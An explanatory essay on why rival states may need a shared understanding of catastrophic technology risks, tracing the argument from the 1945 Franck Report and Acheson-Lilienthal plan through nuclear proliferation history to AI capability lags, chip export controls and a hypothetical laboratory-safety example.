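# Shared international understanding of how to reduce catastrophic technology risks

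## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

Some technologies can do so much harm that a mistake with them in one country endangers the rest. Since the 1940s, some scientists and security thinkers have argued that states, including rivals, therefore need a shared understanding of what the dangers are and which measures reduce them. Physicists in the atomic bomb project made this argument first, and others have since made it about biology and artificial intelligence. Their concern is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm that kills very many people or disables whole societies.

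In plain words, the claim is that a country cannot protect itself from such technologies alone. It needs its rivals to be careful too, and they will be careful only if they see the danger and know what to do about it. As an argument it runs like this:

1. The knowledge behind dangerous technologies spreads beyond the country that first has it.
2. Accidents and misuse in one country can harm people in others.
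3. So no state can make itself safe by its own precautions or by being ahead.
4. Other states will act safely only if they believe in the danger and know what reduces it.
5. Therefore states need a shared understanding of the dangers and of the measures against them.

The usual word for the spread in premise 1 is diffusion, which covers skill and equipment as well as knowledge. Diffusion is hard to stop when a technology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes, because nobody wants to give up the benefits. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is dual-use. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, inspect and run. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that public release makes AI harder to oversee, because it is then very hard to keep track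 of who has the capability, and that the release may be irreversible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that models that help with AI research increase the number of groups able to work at the frontier, which makes a pause harder to arrange.

Some invented numbers illustrate the first three premises. Suppose ten states work with a dangerous technology, and each independently runs a 1 per cent chance a year of an accident that harms everyone. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. A state that eliminates the risk from its own laboratories lowers this only to 8.6 per cent. If it instead leaves its own laboratories as they are and gets the other nine states to halve their risk, the figure falls to about 5.4 per cent. These figures are the same whether or not the state is ahead of the other nine. With only two states, though, perfect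 precautions at home would remove about half the danger, so the argument depends heavily on how widely the knowledge spreads.

The first three premises establish that each state has an interest in the safety of the others. But a state might pursue that interest without its neighbour understanding anything, by denying it materials, threatening it, or sabotaging its laboratories. (Some people defend this kind of deterrence for AI, and a later section discusses their views.) The need for understanding rests on premise 4, which reflects the idea that safety depends on many small decisions inside laboratories and command posts that no outsider can make or watch. A government that does not believe in the danger will take a warning for a trick to slow it down, and one that does believe may still fail if it does not know what works.

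The word "only" in premise 4 is probably too strong, because people can follow a safe procedure they have copied without understanding the reason for it. A more defensible version is that safe conduct is more likely, and lasts longer under pressure, when belief and know-how are present. On that version, shared understanding helps, perhaps a lot, but the argument no longer proves that states need it.

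### Why a head start was not enough

The reasoning is already recognisable in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a secret memorandum that seven scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory wrote as the first atomic bombs neared completion. The report, dated 11 June 1945, reviewed the ways the United States might hope to keep itself safe by its own efforts.

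The committee thought it would be "foolish to hope" that secrecy could protect the United States for more than a few years. The basic facts of nuclear power were known everywhere, Soviet physicists had understood their implications in 1940, and in peacetime the project's own staff would scatter to universities and carry on with related work. Controlling the uranium supply would not work either. The largest known deposits were under Western control, but the committee thought it too unlikely that the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the earth's land, had no large reserves. American industry could certainly produce more and better bombs than other countries, but a larger stockpile would not protect against a surprise attack, and an enemy who feared being outgunned might be more tempted to strike first. The committee guessed that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American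 head start and eight to ten to draw level. The first Soviet test took place in August 1949.

This is premise 3 in an early form, although the harm in view was deliberate attack. Accidents play no part in the committee's case.

The scientists asked that the United States first demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island, before representatives of the allied nations, and that international control follow. One method was to ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to separate bomb material on a large scale. Another, which required more trust, was to allow unrestricted production but account for every pound mined. Both methods would need more than signed agreements, since no nation could stake its existence on the signatures of others. The scientists were confident that the Soviet Union would want an agreement once it considered what might happen to Moscow and Leningrad, and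 they wrote that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way. They therefore assumed that showing other countries the danger would persuade them, but thought that using the bomb suddenly would destroy the belief that America meant what it said about control.

The memorandum also gives advice that fits awkwardly with its first argument. If the government thought agreement unlikely, the committee advised it to postpone even a demonstration, so that other countries would enter the race late, reluctantly and on guesswork. The scientists therefore accepted that secrecy could delay other countries, but they disagreed with anyone who mistook that delay for safety.

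The memorandum came too late to have much chance of changing the decision. On 1 June, the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, had concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Franck took the text to Washington on 12 June, and nine days later the committee reaffirmed its decision (Wikipedia, *Franck Report*). The recommendations did not persuade Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer (Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

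### Control and a community of knowledge

Oppenheimer soon took up the problem that Franck's committee had left to statesmen. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

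The consultants agreed with the Chicago scientists that the American monopoly would end anyway and that sharing knowledge could at most hasten its end. Acheson's committee estimated that the first round of disclosures might save a country able to arm itself within five years as much as a year of work. The consultants admitted that their assumption that the monopoly could not last was perhaps their most controversial, since some people believed no other country could match the American industrial effort.

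The Acheson–Lilienthal Report's own argument starts from dual use. It says that developing atomic energy for power and developing it for bombs are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A promise to use uranium only for power therefore rests on good faith. Every neighbour has reason to doubt that promise, and a country that suspects others of cheating has a motive to cheat too. Inspectors could not settle the doubt. A single plant separating uranium by gaseous diffusion would need an estimated 300 of them, questioning staff of every rank, and they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them.

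The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed giving the dangerous work to an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations would keep safer activities, such as medical tracers, small research reactors, and power reactors running on material "denatured" to make it hard to use in a bomb. This division would make violations easier to recognize. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a national mine is a danger signal as soon as it opens, and nobody has to prove what the owner intends to do with the ore.

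The consultants thought international control could not start while one side knew far more than the others. Delegates at the United Nations would have to understand the field well enough to weigh alternatives and "to recognize that no relevant or significant matters have been withheld". The plan would therefore release American knowledge in stages: first enough theory to judge the proposals, then most of the remaining science once the Authority existed, then industrial know-how as the Authority took over production, and finally how to build the bomb. The report closes by saying that international control presupposes "an international community of knowledge". This is closer to premise 4 than anything in the Franck Report, because it requires the parties to understand the means of control as well as the horror of the weapon.

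The consultants were optimistic partly because of their own experience. The five men had started with very different views and came to agree after studying the facts for a month, and they expected others to do the same. But all five were Americans advising the same government. Rivals can agree on the facts about uranium and still disagree about who should hold the bombs in the meantime.

The plan left that question open in America's favour. It did not require the United States to stop making bombs when talks began, or even when the Authority started work, and it assured American readers that their country would be well placed if the plan collapsed partway through. Yet the Authority's first major task was to survey and control raw materials in every country. The Soviet Union may well have seen these terms as one-sided. Bernard Baruch, whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations,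 amended its terms, and the Soviet Union rejected the amended version, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to Acheson's covering letter (1946), *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. States still found ways to cooperate on nuclear weapons. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) points to the test-ban and non-proliferation regimes they eventually set up, and to safety technologies they shared during the Cold War.

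### Openness before agreement

Barnard and colleagues wanted disclosure to support a scheme of control and proceed at the same pace. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr came to believe instead that openness had to come first, because no government would trust any scheme without it. He had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, learned of the bomb project in England, and spent the following years pressing his view on British and American leaders in private. When that failed, he published it in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). The letter reproduces long passages from his memoranda of 1944, 1945 and 1948, so it also shows how his request changed.

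In July 1944 Niels Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to consult their allies, above all the Soviet Union, before the bomb was finished. He warned that without a timely agreement on control, even a great lead would be temporary, and the lasting danger to everyone might outweigh it. He argued that an early approach could pass for friendly advice, but one made after a long competitive effort would look like coercion, which no great nation would accept. In March 1945 he also proposed a standing committee of experts, attached to an international security organisation, to follow new discoveries and recommend changes in the controls.

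By 1948 the talks at the United Nations were stuck. Bohr blamed a lack of confidence between the two sides, which he attributed to secrecy. He argued that barriers to travel and information had distorted each side's picture of the other and its motives. He now asked Washington to offer immediate mutual openness. His goal was an "open world", in which every country's social conditions and technical enterprises, including military preparations, would be common knowledge. In the 1950 letter he extended the warning beyond nuclear weapons to medical science, which had also "created means of extinguishing life on a terrifying scale".

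No government took this up. Bohr himself acknowledged that it departed from the habits of diplomacy and might seem utopian. He also conceded that openness would require greater changes from countries building new social structures "in temporary seclusion", an indirect reference to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr knew an open world would not be quite in character for the Soviet government and therefore thought very early consultation essential, but by June 1950 it was too late for that.

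Bohr also argued that a state refusing a public offer of openness would in effect admit that it lacked confidence in its own cause. This seems to have been too hopeful. A closed state can keep the offer from its citizens, and the letter first appeared in Russian in October 1985, with an introduction by Suvorov (1985), *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*. Bohr's remedy for distrust requires the most from the governments least inclined to trust, and he offered no good answer to that problem.

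### Accidents, and the safety of one's rivals

Fear of attack drove all of these early proposals. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, based the argument on the risk of error instead in *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. He asked American defence officials to notice that "superiority is not synonymous with security", without asking them to stop pursuing technological superiority.

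Danzig argues that militaries are adopting technologies that are complex, opaque, novel and interactive, including AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems. Experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks suggests that such technologies lead to accidents, sabotage and unintended effects. The best argument for technological superiority is that it strengthens deterrence, but deterrence only discourages deliberate attacks and does not prevent mistakes. Proliferation also "almost invariably closely follows" innovation, so each American advance soon gives similar power to militaries whose safety standards are likely to be lower and less well funded. As these systems spread, they also interact more often. He concludes that pursuing superiority should be expected to increase the risk of losing control, though no one can reliably estimate by how much.

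Deterrence can encourage care, because a government that expects blame and retaliation for a leaked pathogen has a reason to look after its laboratories. But threats can't provide the knowledge of how to be careful, and they are much less effective when nobody can tell whose laboratory was at fault.

Danzig is also sceptical of the common assurance that a human will remain "in the loop". *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, a Breaking Defense article based on an interview with him, explains that operators now see the battlefield through computers, so they have no independent view to check the machine against. In 2003 a Patriot missile battery's computer mistook a British jet for an enemy, the operator did not override it in time, and the jet's two crew members died.

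Some of the remedies lie within one country's power. Danzig wants designers to plan for failure and recovery from the start, and the armed forces to prepare for accidents as seriously as they prepare for enemies. He would add built-in off switches and outside teams that hunt for flaws. But a pathogen, a computer virus or an AI system that another country releases by accident could become America's problem too, and so the United States "must work with its opponents to facilitate their control". The measures he names for this are:

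- agreed reporting systems
- shared controls
- common contingency plans
- norms
- treaties

Most of these already depend on some shared understanding. Two governments cannot agree on what to report until they agree on which events are dangerous, and they cannot follow a common contingency plan without a common picture of what has gone wrong. Danzig similarly said in the interview that rivals should plan together so that both understand "here are the risks of a mistake". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology* described an earlier report of his, on the insecurity of computer networks, which recommended talks with Russia and China about a risk that all three shared.

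Danzig's model is Cold War arms control. He observes that there are nine nuclear powers today, where many experts in the 1960s expected dozens, and he credits the period's negotiations, hotlines and inspections with making the world safer. If that is right, cooperation with opponents can work, but it also means that proliferation does not always follow innovation closely and that states can partly restrain it. Danzig's own comparison suggests that newer technologies may be harder to contain, since a nuclear weapon cannot copy itself or rewrite the code that controls it.

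Recent writing on AI repeats much of this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the assumption that a country grows safer by developing powerful AI quickly and without safeguards, arguing that haste spreads the technology beyond anyone's control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more accepting of competition and relies heavily on export controls and security, but it also expects self-preservation to lead rivals to cooperate "when each side grasps the peril". That condition restates only the half of premise 4 about belief. Two governments may both understand the danger of an AI system slipping out of control and still have no shared idea of how to prevent it.

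## How far does dangerous knowledge spread, and can states hold it back?

The small number of nuclear powers is hard to reconcile with the argument's first premise, that knowledge of dangerous technologies spreads. "Knowledge" here covers several things that spread at different speeds.

Published principles are the theories, measurements and general designs that anyone can read. Working skill is the ability to make the thing function, which people mostly get by practice and from others who have it. The means are the materials, equipment and, for AI, computing power. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis gives what he calls an incomplete list of what a state needs for a bomb besides the will. A library can't supply the things he lists, which include physicists and chemists, enriched uranium or plutonium,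 processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project.

Once the principles behind a technology are published, a state has little hope of suppressing them. Governments sometimes try to prevent publication, as in the December 2026 dispute over cryptographic findings made with AI, but most efforts at control target the skills or means needed to apply the principles.

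### The Soviet bomb and the forecasts

The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later. The Franck committee's guess of three or four years was nearly right. Others with more information did worse. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years, and in July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date. Groves had counted on a Soviet shortage of good uranium and on weak Soviet industry, so he misjudged the country's material and industrial resources.

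The four years between the first American and Soviet tests are nonetheless a poor measure of how fast knowledge spreads by itself. Spies inside the American project, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device followed it closely. The Soviet government also spared no expense. British scientists had worked on the bomb itself at Los Alamos, yet Britain did not test one until October 1952, after the Soviet Union, which suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle.

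### A bomb designed from open literature

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began an experiment to test what people could do with published principles alone. Intelligence analysts had asked throughout the 1950s which country would become the fourth nuclear power. After France tested a bomb in 1960, they began to refer to an unspecified "Nth country" instead, and Livermore borrowed the phrase for its Nth Country Experiment. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has released the experiment's surviving records.

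Livermore gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They were to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, such that even a few would affect a small nation's foreign relations. They could use only open literature and unclassified computing and technical help from the laboratory. The committee that supervised them communicated only in writing because its members worried that a surprised look might reveal that the designers were on the right track.

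The designers chose a plutonium bomb, the harder of the two types the United States used in 1945. They thought it had more potential for later development, and they admitted it was also the more appealing problem. A uranium bomb would have taken them much less time. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that the choice was logical for a scientist but that a real government might care more about quick results. If so, a government in a hurry would need less time for the design than the experiment's designers did.

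Livermore had expected the work to last a year. Dobson and Selden completed their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years, and staged a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They then gave secret briefings at government agencies, and learned whether the design would have worked only after their last briefing at Livermore. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the summary report, told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck.

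The designers thought they had two advantages over wartime Los Alamos. They could read everything published since 1945 on explosives, shock waves and reactors, and they knew a bomb was possible, which the Los Alamos physicists did not. Once a government has tested a weapon in public, it can no longer hide that such a weapon is possible.

The result has limits. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They worked at a weapons laboratory, used its computers, and reported "possible security leaks" both there and in the open literature. The government still withholds the details of those leaks. The three physicists also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing one.

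Above all, nobody built the weapon. Restricted Data's *Weekly Document 8* (2012), a post on a blog about the history of nuclear secrecy, points out that a paper design leaves out making the fissile material, shaping the parts and assembling the device without a fatal accident. Livermore estimated that a plant producing five to ten weapons a year would cost about $60 million at 1960s prices, then about $10 million a year to run. It would need several hundred employees, whereas three people had done the design. Plutonium was the largest expense.

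The experiment therefore supports the first premise about principles, but gives much weaker support to the idea that weapons will follow. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that the world might have fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by the 1970s. By the end of that decade six states had tested a bomb, and a seventh, Israel, almost certainly had an undeclared one. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier to acquiring a bomb.

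### Reading is not doing

Some sociologists think skill has been a serious barrier too. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on the historical record and the recollections of weapon designers. Their case depends on a distinction, reproduced in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy it. Tacit knowledge passes mainly from person to person, because nobody has written it down and perhaps nobody could. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense, and a state that wanted them again would face something closer to reinvention.

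The early history of Los Alamos supports their argument. The physicists thought that producing the plutonium or enriched uranium was the hard part and that turning it into a bomb would be simple. As the two men recounted in The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Frank made a similar point in introducing the Livermore briefings. People after the war had believed in a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to pass on. Ordinary science seems to work this way too. The accelerator physicist Norbert Holtkamp told the Hoover Institution in an interview that major advances often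 come from know-how gained in laboratories and shared through informal contacts, and that reading papers and listening to talks is not enough.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She studied state programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and found that money, trained scientists and access to the literature were often not enough to produce a working weapon. Skills stayed with particular teams and were hard to transfer between sites. Secrecy made this worse because staff who were not allowed to talk to each other could not learn from each other's mistakes.

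The small number of nuclear states is weaker evidence than it appears that tacit knowledge limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Scarce fissile material would also keep the number small, as would treaties, or alliances under which a protected state feels no need for its own bomb. Several countries surely could have built one but decided not to. States that were determined enough, including China, did acquire the skill. The need for tacit knowledge appears to delay such states without stopping them, though it may well stop small groups.

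The principles behind a dangerous technology can spread without the practical skill needed to work with it safely. A team that has read about a dangerous pathogen but never learned from experienced people how to contain it may fail to make a weapon and still have an accident. The risk of accidents could therefore be greater when principles spread ahead of skill than when both spread together.

### How far behind are the followers in AI?

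Researchers can directly measure how fast AI capabilities spread, because they can give the same tests to models from different countries. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index and measures how long other models take to match each level the leading model reaches. Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has come from the United States. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has made a similar estimate for one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April (CAISI, 2026). The best figures on models' skill at attacking computer systems come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and are quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic.

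| Measured by | Who trails whom | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models behind American ones, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models behind the best closed ones, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| AISI, in Clark | Leading open-weight models behind closed ones in cyber skills, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

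Some individual results suggest a smaller gap between American and Chinese models. The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of front-end coding (building what users see on a web page). Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), on Stanford University's yearly AI Index, put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 per cent.

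A small difference in score can still represent several months of work, though, and the results depend heavily on who picks the tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted Moonshot's own published results and found that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's older model, Opus 4.8, on 30 of 35 tests but beat Anthropic's newest, Fable 5, on only 12. The commentator Zvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index put the model exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test, found the model's cyber skills significantly below those of the most recent frontier models.

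The evidence up to the summer of 2026 therefore suggests a lag of four to eight months. The lag behind the true frontier is probably longer, because testers outside the companies mostly compare public models, and developers sometimes hold back their most dangerous ones. Anthropic, for example, judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Five months later, in September, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits at a comparable level, according to a joint investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, published in November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees' Republican chairmen conclude that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in cybersecurity. Five months is only slightly shorter and falls within the British range, but it leaves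 very little time to prepare for a capability that its own developer would not release.

Someone with a blueprint for a bomb still needs the skill to build it, whereas an open-weight model already contains the skill that training stored in its parameters. Someone who downloads the model doesn't need to know how its makers trained it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's objection still applies to building a frontier model and to any physical task that a model can only explain, but it applies much less to tasks that the model performs itself, such as writing code to break into a computer. Developers' safeguards do not help much either, since according to the House investigators a user can strip them from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. AISI, as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, calls the misuse risk from such models "persistent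 and irreversible".

The House investigation also found that AI models are spreading from China to the United States. American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives figures from the report. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one for the models, so spending records are of little use for tracking where the models have gone.

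The chairmen compare this with the Chinese telecommunications equipment that American carriers bought and that Congress later paid to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models would take years and cost taxpayers billions. They are arguing for a policy, and parts of their case, such as the telecommunications comparison, concern dependence on a rival more than danger. But they also describe models that can be copied, altered, renamed and built into other products without anyone having to declare their origin, and that bears on the premise whatever one thinks of the policy. Their main remedy, a national effort to produce American models that companies can download, might reduce dependence on China, but it would not slow the spread of the technology, since people in every other country could presumably download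 those models too.

### Withholding the chips

Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips. Because these are physical goods that have to be shipped, they are the closest equivalent in AI to plutonium. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022.

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending listed goods to certain places, buyers or uses. Much depends on whether officials start from a "presumption of denial", refusing a licence unless the seller can show a good reason to grant it, or decide case by case. In January 2026 the United States moved some chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Sellers had to meet conditions that included independent testing in the United States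 and safeguards against remote use by others.

Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have also needed a licence to obtain these chips through subsidiaries in other countries. The government confirmed this in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese laboratory could still rent chips without importing them, by sending its work over the internet to a data centre in, say, Malaysia.

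A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, and the purpose that BIS (2026) gave was to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions by using computers in third countries. The law firm's summary in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

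- A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them. Data centres linked to work as one count together.
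- Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence in most cases, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The same rule formally removed an export classification for AI model weights, part of a January 2025 scheme that the US government had already stopped enforcing. The government has tightened its controls on the means of developing AI models while giving up a tool for controlling the models themselves.

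The new chip rule is less than three weeks old, so its reported effects on Chinese laboratories are mostly expectations. Unnamed sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, and one source thought the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Export controls don't explain the whole delay, because the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a more capable one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also attributes the pressure on Chinese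 developers to both the chip rule and American companies' own measures.

Longer intervals between releases increase the average lag behind the frontier, even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last one was. Suppose the frontier advances steadily and a laboratory's newest model is always eight months behind on the day it appears. If the laboratory releases a model every six months, each is fourteen months behind just before its successor arrives, and eleven months behind on average. If it releases one every twelve months, the average is fourteen months. Doubling the interval therefore adds three months to the average lag, or less if other laboratories publish models in between.

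The argument that controls gain time rests on facts like these and on the nuclear precedent, where the means to build a weapon have been much harder to get than the scientific principles. A control can be useful even if it only delays followers. If a laboratory has to wait longer for computing power, its rivals and people working on defenses everywhere have that much more time.

The opposing claim is that controls lead a rival to learn to do without what is withheld, and there is some evidence for it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations are using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to make up for scarce chips. Z.AI responded to its own troubles by releasing a smaller model in November, with a new design that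 it says matches models roughly three to four times as large. Restrictions on American chips also give Chinese buyers a reason to support domestic chipmakers, which has worried American officials. When the US government allowed H200 sales in January, BIS (2026) justified the decision by saying the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Substitutes have limits, however. A laboratory that relies on distillation needs access to a better model, so it stays behind, and the American companies can tighten that access. Once others copy an efficient design, it helps those with more chips at least as much as it helps its inventor. The stronger worry is that a domestic chip industry might eventually leave the United States with nothing to withhold.

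Epoch's figures cannot establish whether the controls worked. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, while Washington was intermittently tightening the controls. The controls may have failed to widen the gap, or they may have kept it from closing, and we cannot observe what would have happened without them. The controls were also inconsistent. In November 2025, the United States suspended for a year a rule extending restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, in exchange for Chinese concessions on rare earths and other minerals, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes. This exchange shows that the United States was not using the controls only to buy time for safety.

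In my judgment, controls on chips very probably slow the training of new frontier models by some months, but they do almost nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

### What a delay is worth

The value of those months depends on how a state uses them. Suppose one country develops a dangerous AI capability and begins work on a defence the same day. Its lead lasts 8 months and the defence takes 24 months to build. Other countries then hold the capability for 24 − 8 = 16 months before the defence exists. The table repeats the example with other hypothetical numbers.

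| Case | Lead (months) | Time to build the defence (months) | Others hold the capability with no defence (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Controls add three months to the lead | 11 | 24 | 13 |
| Quicker work on the defence | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Substitutes cut the next lead to five months | 5 | 24 | 19 |

In this example, if a control adds three months to the country's lead but leads to substitutes that cut the next lead by three months, the country gains nothing over the two rounds. Finishing the defence six months sooner would help more than the control, and the benefit would not wear off in the same way. To close the gap by delay alone, the country would have to triple its lead to 24 months, well beyond the largest gap that Epoch has recorded between American and Chinese models.

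The subtraction also leaves out the risk of an accident in the leader's own laboratories, which hold the capability for the full 24 months without a defence. Such an accident could harm everyone, however well the controls work.

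## What exactly would states need to understand in common?

The argument relies on shared understanding between governments to prevent accidents in laboratories that already have a dangerous capability. "Shared understanding" is vague, so it is more useful to break it into parts. Suppose two rival states, North and South, each run a laboratory that alters a respiratory germ so that it spreads more easily, and neither state wants the germ to escape.

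| What they need to share | They agree if | They disagree if |
|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong, and how | Both think an infected worker without symptoms could carry the germ home | One believes that only a thief or saboteur could get it out |
| How likely and how bad it is | Both put the chance of an escape near 1 in 100 a year and expect a pandemic to follow | One puts it at 1 in 10,000 and expects a local outbreak |
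| Which measures reduce it | Both would isolate exposed staff | One relies on guards and fences |
| Which observation should trigger action | Both would warn the other when an exposed worker develops a fever | One would wait for 100 confirmed cases |
| Knowledge of each other's view | Each knows that the other thinks as it does | Each assumes that the other does not |

States don't need identical estimates of a risk to agree on a precaution. If isolating staff is worthwhile whenever the yearly chance of a pathogen escaping exceeds 1 in 1,000, then a state that estimates 1 in 50 and one that estimates 1 in 200 will both do it. They need to agree more closely on when to alert each other to an outbreak. If cases double every three days, an outbreak takes about 20 days to grow from one case to 100. If one state expects a call at the first fever but its rival plans to call only at 100 cases, the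 first state will spend those 20 days thinking that all is well, and may afterwards conclude that its rival hid the outbreak on purpose.

### Trust, treaties and experts

Two states can share all of this and still not trust each other. Each may expect the other to conceal a leak out of embarrassment, even if both understand the germ well. They also don't need the same values. One government may want to save lives and the other to protect its exports, but both will want the germ contained. Shared understanding is also different from a treaty, because a state can accept a treaty's obligations without understanding the danger, or understand the danger and still refuse them. Shared understanding does require some trust, though, because each state has to believe what the other says it thinks.

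Consensus among scientists is harder to separate from shared understanding between states, because governments learn about germs mostly from scientists. Suppose virologists in both countries agree on a list of precautions, but South's government ignores it because its security service thinks the list is a foreign attempt to slow the programme. The scientists then share an understanding that the states lack. A sensible test of whether states share a belief is whether the people who can order a laboratory to stop, or call a rival, would act on it. Scientists who run laboratories can still tighten their own procedures, so their agreement may reduce the risk without government involvement.

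States can also accept the same measure for different reasons. North might isolate exposed staff to prevent infection, and South to keep them away from foreign spies. Isolation works equally well in both countries while it lasts. But South has no reason to continue once the spy scare passes, and it may see no reason to report an isolated worker's illness. Agreement on the measure alone is still useful, and it may be enough for one simple precaution.

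The case is more awkward when a state learns of a danger through secret work. Suppose North and South each discover, in separate classified programmes, that the germ passes through a common type of air filter. Both know the danger and the remedy, but neither knows that the other knows. If South quietly replaces its filters, North might think it was preparing for an attack. North could repeat the finding with unclassified methods and publish the result. It could also recommend better filters without giving a reason, but South would have good grounds to suspect such advice.

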